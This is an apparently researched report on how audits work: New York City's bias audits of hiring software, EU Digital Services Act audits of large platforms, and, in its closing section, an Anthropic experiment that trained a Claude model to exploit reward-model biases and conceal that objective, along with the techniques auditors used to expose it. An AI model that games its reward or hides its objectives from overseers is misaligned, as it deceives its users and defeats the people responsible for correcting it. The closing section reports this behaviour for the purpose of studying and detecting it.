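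In September 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had wilfully lied on 26 occasions, including about data privacy and the outside investigation of app developers that followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. The next month a judge ordered the company to pay $25 billion, a much larger penalty than the FTC's, as reported in Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*. The case concerned Meta's statements to the public, so the verdict does not show whether assessors working under the new order missed anything.

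## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

In July 2023 New York City became the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial AI software. Under Local Law 144, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor examine the tools every year and must publish the results. Earlier audits of hiring software were voluntary, and the companies that sold the software commissioned them, as HireVue and pymetrics did in 2020.

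### Two voluntary audits

HireVue sells video interview software that can also score candidates. Its customers have included Walmart and Goldman Sachs. In 2019 AI researchers described its analysis of candidates' faces as "digital snake oil", according to HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022). The company later hired ORCAA, a consultancy founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers only HireVue's ready-made assessments for campus and early-career recruits, not those it customises for particular employers.

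HireVue (2021) announced the results in a press release about its leadership in the "transparent and ethical use of AI in hiring". The release quoted ORCAA's conclusion that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues", which a reader could easily take to apply to everything HireVue sold. In a separate post, *Industry leadership*, HireVue described its auditors as "third party" although it had hired them.

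The pymetrics audit went deeper than ORCAA's, which had relied on documents. Researchers at Northeastern University, led by Christo Wilson, examined the source code of the company's screening tool in the summer of 2020, under a research contract with pymetrics as the named sponsor. They mainly checked whether the code correctly applied the four-fifths rule, a federal rule of thumb for spotting possible discrimination, as pymetrics' documentation described. According to the Northeastern report, the audit focused on the company's claim that it complied with its own interpretation of federal guidelines.

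As in PwC's work for Facebook, the auditors tested a statement that the client had made about itself. A favourable result could show that pymetrics did what it said, but not that it had interpreted the guidelines well or that high-scoring candidates did better at their jobs. Frida Polli, the chief executive of pymetrics, told HR Brew in 2022 that a study of the tool's validity was under review for publication.

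Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2022), in *A Silicon Valley love triangle*, criticized the pymetrics audit as an example of developers fixing an audit's scope in advance. The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms* (2021) asked whether such audits reduced bias or were just good publicity. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* examined early hiring audits and the incentives behind them. It concluded that auditing would not produce accountability on its own, and called for agreed standards and oversight by regulators.

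The Northeastern researchers described their audit as "one critical step" towards accountability. They argued that employers and the public need to know whether a vendor has actually implemented its promises in code. Wilson posted the report and the sponsorship contract online. ORCAA stated the limited scope of its audit in the report's title. In Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021), HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, said she was struck by how widely ORCAA had looked for people affected by the algorithms.

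These are reasonable answers to the charge that the auditors hid something, but they don't address the complaint about scope. A client that chooses what an auditor examines can keep a weak product out of the audit. A law could remove that choice by specifying what every audit must cover.

### What Local Law 144 requires

The City Council passed the law in 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wrote the detailed rules and enforces them. The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to give candidates a score, classification or ranking, if the software "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment. The department's rules define this narrowly, so the law applies only if an employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of a human recruiter.

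Industry lobbying influenced that definition, according to *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), as summarised in *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025). *Auditing Work* examined public comments on the draft rules and also linked lobbying to the law's narrow focus on race and sex, which leaves out disability, age and pregnancy.

An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The rules, published with the statute in the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), disqualify anyone who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, works for the employer or the vendor, or has a financial interest in either. ORCAA and the Northeastern team would probably both have qualified under these rules. But employers still choose and pay their auditors. European platform law goes further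 by limiting what other services an auditor can sell to the company it audits.

The employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Violations carry fines of $500 to $1,500 a day. Wright, Muenster and colleagues point out in *Null Compliance* (2024) that the law does not specify whether each tool, applicant or job advertisement counts as a separate violation.

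Unlike the pollution rules in Gujarat, Local Law 144 sets no limit on the disparities a tool may show. An employer whose audit shows a large racial disparity can keep using the tool if it publishes the figures, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The Council expected that publication would let candidates avoid employers with biased tools, and that employers would then demand fairer ones.

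### How the impact ratio works

The audit centres on a number called the impact ratio. For a tool that decides who advances to the next stage, the auditor calculates:

selection rate = applicants from a group who advance ÷ all applicants from that group

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

Suppose a tool screens 80 men and 60 women.

| Invented figures | Men | Women |
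|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 80 | 60 |
| Advanced by the tool | 40 | 27 |
| Selection rate | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and warrants further investigation. The women's ratio of 0.90 is above that threshold, but it would have been about 0.77 if only 23 women had advanced. Auditors repeat the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, such as Black women.

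Even a correct calculation can miss a disparity. If a tool scores applicants rather than selecting them, the law defines each group's rate as the share of its members who score above the median for the whole sample. Suppose ten men and ten women apply, and five of each score above the median. Both groups have a rate of 0.5, so the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the five highest scorers, and four of them are men, the interview rate is 0.4 for men and 0.1 for women. The impact ratio for interviews, the outcome that matters to the applicants, is 0.25.

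Missing data can also change the impact ratio. Suppose another 30 people in the first example did not state their sex. If all 30 were women and none advanced, the women's selection rate would be 27 ÷ 90, or 0.30, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.90 to 0.60. If all 30 women advanced instead, the ratio would rise to about 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to published audits and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, which they acknowledge is unlikely. When they assumed that people with missing data resembled the other applicants, the share fell to 28 per cent.

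The impact ratio also does not measure whether a tool picks good employees. A program that scored applicants at random would advance men and women at about the same rate, so its ratio would be close to 1, but it would be useless for hiring. To test whether a tool's scores predict job performance, an auditor would have to compare them with how people later performed in the job, which Local Law 144 does not require.

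The law lets auditors use "test data" if there are too few real applicants for a statistically meaningful result, and 16 per cent of the published audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected used it. Some of these auditors generated the scores with a random-number function, so their ratios are little or no evidence of how the tool treats real people.

### How many employers published audits

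In October and November 2023, a few months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for audits as a job applicant might. The students covered 391 employers, mainly ones that had recently hired Cornell graduates. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking through its website and its profiles on two job sites. The researchers then checked the students' findings and asked employers to correct any mistakes.

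Eighteen employers, about 5 per cent of the sample, had posted an audit, 13 had posted a notice telling applicants about the tool, and 11 had done both. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted audits. The sample leaned towards professional jobs, and the students could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

These figures do not show that 95 per cent of employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website might use no automated tools, might use them in a way the law does not cover, or might have hidden an unflattering result. An outsider cannot tell whether the employer should have published an audit, a problem the researchers call "null compliance".

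The published audits were mostly favourable. The 18 employers had posted 13 different reports containing 386 impact ratios, and only nine of them were below 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but there are signs that employers held back bad results. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had removed a report with two low ratios before the students began their search.

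Gerchick and colleagues later assembled a larger collection of 116 audits, published between July 2023 and November 2024. In 53 per cent of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This figure counts audits, whereas the earlier nine out of 386 counts individual ratios. The reports in the earlier study contained about 30 ratios each on average, so a small share of low ratios, spread across many audits, could produce both results. The researchers also had more time to find unfavourable audits for the later collection. It still included audits from only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

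Nobody has repeated a sample of New York's bias audits, as the engineering colleges did with pollution audits in Gujarat, so it is unclear how much the favorable results are due to fair tools, selective publication or poor measurement.

### The auditors' experience

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, and Data & Society, an American one, held 15 interviews with 17 auditors and other experts about the law. Groves and colleagues reported the research in *Auditing Work*, and the institute's *Code & conduct* (2024) drew policy lessons from it.

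Auditors often described access to data as their greatest obstacle. Most employers rent their hiring software from a vendor, which holds the training data and the details of how the system works. The law places its duties on the employer, so an auditor's client may want to cooperate but lack the necessary information. New York could not easily regulate vendors based elsewhere.

The interviewees also complained of unclear standards. Cen and Alur (2024) explain in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to access a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors can exclude data from particular periods if they disclose the choice. Some interviewees feared that unscrupulous firms would use this freedom to select flattering data.

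An impact ratio should never exceed 1, because it compares each group's selection rate with that of the group selected most often. Yet Gerchick and colleagues found a ratio above 1 in 54 per cent of audits. Auditors had disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. The rules also allow auditors to leave out groups that make up less than 2 per cent of the data, which often removes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants from the results. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who work for the audit firm Eticas, describe similar problems with the ratio and with unreliable data in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*.

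Some auditors drew conclusions that their data could not support. One firm declared that tools "passed" even though it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit from that firm in which a tool failed. The law makes this kind of audit washing easy because it requires numbers but gives no guidance on how to decide from them whether a tool passes.

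The Ada Lovelace Institute concluded that the law had "resoundingly failed" to create a strong system of independent auditing that made hiring fairer. It credited the law with giving auditors a standard test, and some auditors said clients had adopted broader safeguards because of the law. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that other employers had stopped using the tools altogether, even though nobody was enforcing the law. Dropping the tools reduces the number of decisions a biased algorithm can affect, but human recruiters can be biased too, and the law does not require anyone to measure their bias.

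### The Comptroller's re-check

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. He called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the department's compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

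The department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found 17 possible violations, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). *CM Won Introduces AI Oversight Bill*, an article in the local newspaper Queens Ledger, also reports potential problems in more than half of the 32 cases. The Comptroller could not rule that any of these companies had broken the law, and the department might have had an explanation for some of the cases. Even so, a few borderline cases could not account for such a large difference.

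The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, including directing complaints to the right place, strengthening technical review and looking for employers that do not come forward (Hoodline, 2026).

### Why so few audits appeared

Employers' discretion probably explains more of the missing audits than anything else. Of the 26 employers that replied to Wright and colleagues, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Some may have been right, and those that replied may not be typical. Two companies can use identical software and have different legal duties, depending on how much weight each says it gives to the scores. An employer that wants to avoid an audit can say that its recruiters weigh other factors just as heavily, and an outsider has little chance of disproving this.

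Employers also have a legal reason not to publish their audit results. A published ratio below 0.8 can become evidence in a federal investigation or private lawsuit, so a lawyer might advise a client to risk the city's fine instead. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, based on one violation every day. That is more than the $365,000 settlement in the first federal case over algorithmic hiring bias, which they cite as an example of the larger legal risk. The fine was a weak deterrent mainly because employers did not expect to pay it. Gerchick and colleagues, writing in 2025, knew of no enforcement action under the law.

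The city's reliance on complaints made that expectation reasonable. Applicants who never learn that software rejected them won't complain, and those who suspect it can't know how much weight the employer gave to the score. Wright and colleagues had heard of no complaints by the time they published. They attribute the department's passive approach to the law, which they read as giving it no power to investigate on its own initiative. This may be too generous to the department, which did review 32 companies. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a guide to the department by the law firm WilmerHale, deals mostly with consumer protection but also notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas.

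A lack of technical skill best explains why the department missed possible violations that the Comptroller found. Both teams examined the same companies under the same law, so vague definitions and missing complaints can't account for the difference. The department may also have put too little effort into its reviews.

More expert staff could catch defective audits and missing notices, but they would still struggle to show that an employer had wrongly exempted itself. Wright and colleagues would therefore extend the law to any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result. Gerchick and colleagues would make employers register an audit with the regulator before using a tool. This would give the regulator a list of known users and make it harder for an employer to explain its use of an unregistered tool.

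### What changed in 2026

The department promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI is one of the busiest auditors under the law, so it stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

The department also gained a new commissioner, Samuel Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has expanded the department's budget, staff and technical capabilities, and that it now has a Research and Analytics Division for complex investigations that rely on data. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine set out a strategy for AI in the autumn that emphasised enforcing existing laws.

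The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. In May, seven City Council members were backing a separate bill to create an AI watchdog.

The extra staff and the new division address the weakness that the Comptroller's re-check exposed. But employers still have discretion over whether the law covers them, and there is still no limit on the disparities that an audit may reveal. Illinois has addressed the second problem directly through its human rights law, which has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026 (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

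It is too early to tell how much of the New York department's new capacity will go to hiring software. In November 2026, WilmerHale advised companies to list their automated employment tools, among other things, but most of its warnings were about prices, hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel.

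## Audits of large platforms under the EU Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to commission an independent audit every year. These audits cover much more than those required by New York's hiring law. Auditors must judge how a platform handles illegal content, advertising and children's safety, and how it runs the recommender algorithms that determine what each user sees. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also investigate platforms and fine them up to 6 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover.

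The audits cover "very large" platforms and search engines, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The Commission decides which services qualify. In August 2026 it added Reddit and Roblox as platforms and ChatGPT as a search engine, according to Peers (2026) in *Digital Services Act*.

### The rules on auditors and access

Article 37 of the Act lets the platform choose its auditor and makes the platform pay. It also limits the ties between them, in terms reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*:

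- The auditor must not have sold the platform other services connected with the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must agree not to do so for 12 months afterwards.
- It must not have audited the platform under the Act for more than ten years in a row.
- Its fee must not depend on the result.
- It must have proven technical skill, expertise in risk management and a record of professional ethics.

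*Proposed Digital Services Act Recommendations for strengthening auditing regime* (2021), from CEP, a group that campaigns against extremism, went further, recommending an industry-wide fund to pay the auditors and a change of auditor every several years. Lawmakers did not adopt the fund.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the detailed rules. The platform checks that its auditor meets the conditions, and a firm that audits the company's financial accounts may also do this work. Before the audit starts, the platform must describe its internal controls and hand over the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. It must then give the auditor access to all necessary data, documents, staff, premises and computer systems, including test environments. Few outside evaluators of AI models have a legal right to similar access.

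The auditor reaches one of three conclusions on each duty: "positive" if the platform complied, "negative" if it did not, and "positive with comments" if it complied but the auditor suggests improvements or has remarks on the platform's benchmarks. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. An auditor who cannot reach a conclusion must explain why.

The platform then has a month to respond to any recommendations. It may reject them if it gives reasons and sets out any alternative measures. It must publish the audit report within three months, but it can remove confidential information. The report must include the contract between the platform and the auditor.

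### Platforms' definitions as audit criteria

Many of the Act's duties use words that need interpretation, such as "timely", "frequently" and "appropriate". Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, reports that the accounting firm EY, in its first audit of Facebook, copied the text of each duty into its report as the audit criterion. Where Facebook's owner, Meta, had its own definition of a term, EY added that. Under the contract, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation, and EY said that Meta was responsible for defining ambiguous terms.

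Facebook, for example, defined "timely" handling of users' complaints as taking no more than 72 hours. The Act also requires platforms to suspend people who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content. Facebook set the threshold at seven violations in a year, which led to a 24-hour block. Holznagel found no instance in which EY called one of Meta's definitions inadequate.

As in PwC's assessments of Facebook, the auditee's own account became part of the audit standard. EY can defend this by pointing to the delegated regulation, under which audit criteria should be based on the benchmarks the platform supplies. An auditor who considers a benchmark too weak can still find the platform compliant by that benchmark and add a comment. Holznagel argues that the provision on benchmarks can only refer to ways of measuring that are compatible with the Act, since Article 37 requires auditors to assess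 compliance with the Act and not with a platform's reading of it. That is the better interpretation of the law as a whole, but the European Commission's wording makes it easy for cautious auditors to avoid it.

Auditors also disagree about what a duty means. Platforms must let influencers label their posts as advertising, and DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared audit reports on eight platforms popular with influencers. The auditors interpreted this duty differently and tested it with varying rigour, but all eight platforms passed.

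### One duty at Facebook

Under Article 27(3) of the Act, if a platform's recommender algorithms offer several ways of ordering content, the platform must let users choose one and change their choice at any time. The setting must be easy to reach from the part of the service where the ranked content appears.

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared how auditors tested this in the first round of reports. EY inspected Facebook and "ascertained" that the setting existed, that users could change it at any time and that it was easy to find. It concluded that Facebook complied. EY's report on Instagram was almost identical.

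These checks address most of the wording of Article 27(3), but a setting could pass them and still have little effect on what people see, or revert to the default when the user closes the app. Campaigners had complained that Facebook and Instagram did not keep the user's choice of a feed that does not rely on profiling, an option required under Article 38. Holznagel notes that EY did not raise this as a problem, and suggests that EY had never worked out what an effective choice would require.

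Other auditors tested the same duty differently. At YouTube, EY compared recommendations before and after changing the settings, which is closer to testing whether they work. At TikTok, the accounting firm KPMG said it could not get enough evidence about all the algorithm changes to determine whether the settings had worked throughout the year.

Solarova and colleagues found that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor, KPMG, admitted that its evidence was limited, while Facebook and YouTube, audited by EY, passed despite similar difficulties. The results therefore do not show that TikTok gave its users less control, since KPMG may have demanded more evidence than EY did. Strictly, KPMG should have reached no conclusion where it lacked evidence, because "negative" under the delegated regulation means that the auditor is reasonably sure the platform broke the rule.

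Solarova and colleagues propose testing the algorithms with simulated users. For Article 27(3), an auditor could create pairs of accounts that behave identically, change the setting on one account in each pair and measure how far their feeds diverge. Repeating this through the year would show whether an update had weakened the setting's effect. However, small choices, such as how long each simulated user stays online, can change the result.

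Testing an algorithm's behaviour directly also avoids relying on what the platform says about it. In research that Solarova and colleagues cite, TikTok told users that it had recommended a video because "You commented on similar videos". It attached this explanation to 34 per cent of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything.

Their comparison covers four public reports. The auditors may have described further tests in confidential annexes.

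### Results of the first two rounds

The first audit reports appeared in late 2024 and covered 19 services. EY, Deloitte and KPMG, three of the Big Four accounting firms, carried out 17 of the audits. KPMG found that every report except those on X and Wikipedia followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for checking information other than financial accounts. Auditors using the standard inspect documents, interview staff, watch procedures and sometimes repeat them. Solarova and colleagues object that these methods suit controls that stay the same from day to day, whereas recommender algorithms change constantly.

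*From regulation to reality*, an article in KPMG's professional journal Compact, counted 18 of the 19 overall opinions as negative. KPMG's later *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) put the share at 84 per cent, or 16 services, and recorded two with no overall opinion. In the second round, published in late 2025, 19 of 23 services received negative opinions. Only the livestreaming pornography site Stripchat received an entirely positive report.

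These overall figures look alarming only because one failure is enough for a negative opinion. At the level of individual duties, 72 per cent of conclusions were positive in the first round and 79 per cent in the second, while negative conclusions fell from 11 to 6 per cent. Those shares add up to 100 per cent only without the duties that auditors declined to judge. A selection from the second round includes them:

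| Duty, second round (KPMG) | Positive | With comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risks to society | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce those risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Avoid deceptive design | 50% | 30% | 5% | 15% |
| Protect minors | 52% | 24% | 10% | 14% |
| Tell people promptly what happened to content they reported | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |

Auditors were most willing to fail platforms on the last duty, which they can check by comparing dates and reading the notices. They rarely failed platforms on the first two duties, which are the most important and the hardest to define. These require a platform to identify and reduce the dangers its service creates for elections, public health and fundamental rights, among other things.

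Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 first-round audit reports and found that auditors mostly checked whether a platform had a documented process for assessing systemic risks. For example, a platform must carry out a new assessment before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when to do so, but did not say whether any particular feature should have had an assessment.

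EY, KPMG and Deloitte also included a general disclaimer in reports that they offered no assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of algorithms. The delegated regulation allows some of this restraint, because it requires auditors to test an algorithm only if they have "reasonable doubts" about compliance or consider a test necessary. But Holznagel argues that research, journalism and insider leaks have already given auditors plenty of reason to doubt the recommender systems of large social networks.

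The 19 first-round audits also had significant problems in how they verified the platforms' published statistics, according to Zornetta's *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026). The choice of sample can limit which moderation errors an auditor can find. Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025), in *Doing Audits Right?*, point out that a sample of posts visible on a platform excludes everything its moderators have removed. An auditor who uses only such a sample may find illegal posts that the moderators missed, but cannot find lawful posts that they wrongly deleted.

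Some of the improvement between rounds is probably real, since platforms had another year to correct their procedures. But KPMG is itself an auditor, and its figures suggest lenient grading. It found no negative conclusions on recommender systems in the second round, although many platforms still gave too little detail about how their algorithms weigh factors. The Act requires platforms to explain the relative importance of the main factors, so auditors could arguably have graded some of these shortcomings as failures instead of only commenting on them.

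### Duties that auditors declined to judge

EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions in its first audit of Facebook, including those on risk, minors, deceptive design and the reporting of illegal content. KPMG gave no conclusion on six provisions in its audit of TikTok. Both auditors explained that the Commission was investigating the platform and might hold important evidence they had not seen. The European Contact Group, an association of large audit firms, had advised its members to withhold conclusions in many such cases.

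This caution has some merit, because an auditor should not claim to be reasonably sure of a conclusion if it knows that strong contrary evidence may exist. Albert suggests that auditors also fear legal claims if the Commission later contradicts them.

However, EY could have gathered its own evidence, since it reported that Meta had cooperated fully. Holznagel adds that nothing in Article 37 expressly allows an auditor to skip a duty because a regulator is investigating it. The delegated regulation also requires auditors to examine a matter more closely when outside information raises doubts. An investigation is therefore a reason for more testing, and the auditor could still state that the Commission might have other evidence.

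X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, judged how the company managed risks even though the Commission had begun investigating X in December 2023. It was the only first-round auditor to give negative conclusions on risk-management duties. FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks. X claimed it had separately assessed risks from data but could not produce the assessment.

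FTI also questioned X's policy of leaving borderline posts online but showing them to fewer people. X treated the policy only as a way to reduce harm, but FTI expected it to also consider the harm from leaving the posts up. FTI used published readability tests to assess whether X's terms of service were "intelligible", which counters the objection that auditors cannot give vague words a usable meaning.

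X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on risk, citing the Commission's investigation and uncertainty about the law. For the second round it hired BDO, a member of the European Contact Group. BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. KPMG's study found that BDO reached no negative conclusion on any individual duty in that round, although its overall opinion was negative because of the number of investigations.

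Albert believes that X replaced a critical auditor with one it could expect to stay silent. X's motive is unproven, and changing auditors can be beneficial, which is why some other European audit rules require it. But the Act's limits on fees and other services did not prevent the change. A platform that dislikes its auditor's findings can choose another firm, and the Commission has no right to approve the choice, unlike the US Federal Trade Commission, which has that right over Facebook's privacy assessor.

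### Audit conclusions and the Commission's findings

On 5 December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million in its first finding that a platform had broken the Act. According to Pingen's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (2026), the Commission found that X had misled users by selling the blue tick that once marked verified accounts, kept an inadequate public archive of its advertisements, and restricted researchers' access to public data. BDO's report, which had appeared about a week earlier, contained no conclusion on these duties. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports that the Commission approved X's plan for complying in July 2026.

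The Commission has since acted against other platforms on matters their auditors had left open:

| Matter | Auditor's conclusion | Commission |
|---|---|---|
| X: blue tick, advertising archive, researchers' access | None (BDO, 2025) | Violation, December 2025 |
| X: assessing and reducing risks | Partly negative (FTI, 2024) | Still investigating in December 2025 |
| Facebook: reporting illegal content | None on ease of use (EY, 2024) | Meta promised changes, November 2026 |
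| TikTok: "For You" feed | None on risks or minors (KPMG, 2024) | Preliminary violation, November 2026 |
| Facebook and Instagram: scam advertisements | None on risks (EY, 2024) | Preliminary violation, December 2026 |

The case about reporting illegal content is the clearest missed opportunity. According to CNA's *Meta avoids EU fine after pledge to make reporting illicit posts easier* (2026), the EU's technology chief said people would no longer have to click up to 20 times to report a post. In 2024, EY confirmed that Facebook sent a receipt to people who reported content, but declined to judge whether the reporting system was easy to use. An auditor could have counted the clicks on a phone without seeing the Commission's evidence.

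Auditing the scam advertisements would have taken more work. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes millions of deceptive advertisements, some with AI-generated images of public figures. The Commission preliminarily found that Meta had identified the risk, but that the risk remained largely unchanged through the company's first four annual risk assessments. An auditor could have asked what Meta had done about it each year.

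Two of these cases remain open. The European Commission (2026) describes its finding on TikTok as preliminary, and Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reports that the Commission told the company to change the feed. Meta can still contest the finding on scams. The case about reporting illegal content ended with a promise, so Meta avoids a fine, and the Commission does not decide whether there was a violation.

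The shopping platform Temu cannot be compared for the second round because it had not published an audit report by December 2025. Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026) reports that the Commission later fined Temu €200 million.

These cases don't show how often auditors are right or wrong, because in almost every one the auditor had expressed no opinion for the Commission to confirm or contradict. This will probably continue, since under the audit firms' own guidance auditors withdraw from auditing a duty once the Commission opens an investigation into it. The Commission also investigates where it already suspects a violation, so its cases provide little evidence about the hundreds of positive conclusions on other duties.

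Any future disagreement between an auditor and the Commission would need careful interpretation, because the two may examine different months, see different evidence or apply different definitions, and a court may later overrule the Commission. Agreement can also mislead. FTI knew about the investigation of X when it wrote its report, so its criticism was not entirely independent of the Commission's suspicions. Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* notes that the Commission keeps the evidence from its investigations confidential, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether an audit contributed to a case.

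The Commission could find out how often a positive conclusion is wrong by re-testing a random sample of the duties on which platforms had passed. Engineering colleges re-tested pollution readings this way in Gujarat.

### The case for the regime

The delegated regulation calls these audits "one among several sources of information" for regulators, and the Commission never meant them to settle whether a platform had broken the law. They have been useful as a source of information. They record hundreds of checks in a common format, and auditors have identified many late notices, incomplete statistics and faulty advertising archives.

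Publication has also made the audits' weaknesses visible. Holznagel could criticise EY's refusal to interpret the law because the contract was attached to the report, and Facebook's tolerance of repeat offenders because the report disclosed how Facebook defined them. The public versions of PwC's privacy assessments hid much of this kind of detail. Most employers in the New York studies published no audit, whereas all of the first 19 services audited in Europe published theirs.

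The Commission can act without waiting for an auditor's verdict. By the end of 2025 it had sent 58 requests for information and opened 15 investigations, according to KPMG. Peers explains that if a platform ignores a finding against it, the Commission can impose further, very high fines for each day of delay. A platform can therefore face penalties even if its auditor has raised no concerns, although the investigations have been slow. The one into Meta's scam advertisements began in April 2024 and had reached only a preliminary finding by December 2026.

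The Commission can also replace platforms' definitions with its own. In the first round of audits, EY accepted Meta's view that it knew with "reasonable certainty" that a user was a minor if the user had given an age under 18. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that Commission guidelines of July 2025 no longer treat a self-declared age as sufficient for protecting minors. The guidelines are not binding, but they give auditors an outside standard for questioning a platform's benchmark.

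ChatGPT's first audit under the Act should be complete by about the end of 2027, since the audited period begins four months after designation and the auditor then has a year. The model behind ChatGPT is covered by the EU's AI Act. Under the delegated regulation, auditors of services that use large language models are to examine the company's controls first and choose their tests based on how strong those controls are. If ChatGPT's auditor follows the practice of the first two rounds, it may spend most of its time on the controls and little on how the chatbot behaves.

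## Searching a language model for a hidden objective: a test of auditors' skill and access

An auditor who tests a chatbot's behaviour directly can still miss a serious fault. Normally nobody would know, because there is no complete list of the model's faults to check the auditor's findings against. Some researchers avoid this problem by running an auditing game, in which one team plants a fault in a model and a second team tries to find it without knowing what it is.

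Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published an influential game of this kind, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, in March 2025. The VentureBeat article *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* describes how they built the model and which teams found the fault.

### The planted objective

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a separate program that scores answers. If the reward model has a bias, the chatbot can learn to exploit it instead of helping the user. The Anthropic researchers deliberately produced an extreme case in a version of Claude, the company's chatbot:

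1. They invented 52 biases that reward models might have and taught Claude about them. One was a preference for recipes that include chocolate, whether or not it suits the dish. Another was a preference for a style of variable name that Python programmers normally avoid.
2. They trained Claude to seek high scores from reward models, even at the expense of what users wanted.
3. They trained it to hide this objective when anyone asked about it.

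Four teams then investigated the model for a few days. Three had its weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model questions and read its answers through an API, the interface that customers' software uses. That team failed to find the objective despite extensive efforts.

One successful technique exploited a gap in the third step. A language model can write either side of a conversation, but the researchers had trained Claude to hide the objective only when it wrote the assistant's side. Marks told VentureBeat that when they made it write the user's next message instead, it sometimes revealed the objective outright.

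Teams also used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features people can interpret. Some features linked to the hidden objective were active even when the question was harmless.

### Why the fourth team failed

The fourth team mostly had to rely on talking to the assistant, which the researchers had trained to keep the objective secret. Chocolate in an odd recipe looks like a harmless quirk to someone who hasn't seen the list of biases. The team also had no training data to search for an explanation, which was probably a large handicap. When Anthropic later gave automated agents the same task, searching the training data and examining the model's internals were key to solving it.

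The game does not show how much each kind of access contributed, because the three successful teams had both weights and data. Only one team had low access, so its failure could also be partly due to skill or luck. Having the model write the user's message requires only an interface that lets the auditor mark where the user's turn begins, not access to the weights. Ordinary chat services usually don't allow this, but a slightly more flexible API might have been enough for the low-access team to succeed.

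### What each level of access can rule out

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) had made the general case for deeper access more than a year earlier. Its main point about black-box testing is that a single harmful answer proves a fault exists, but a long run of good answers cannot prove there is none, because nobody can try every possible input. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

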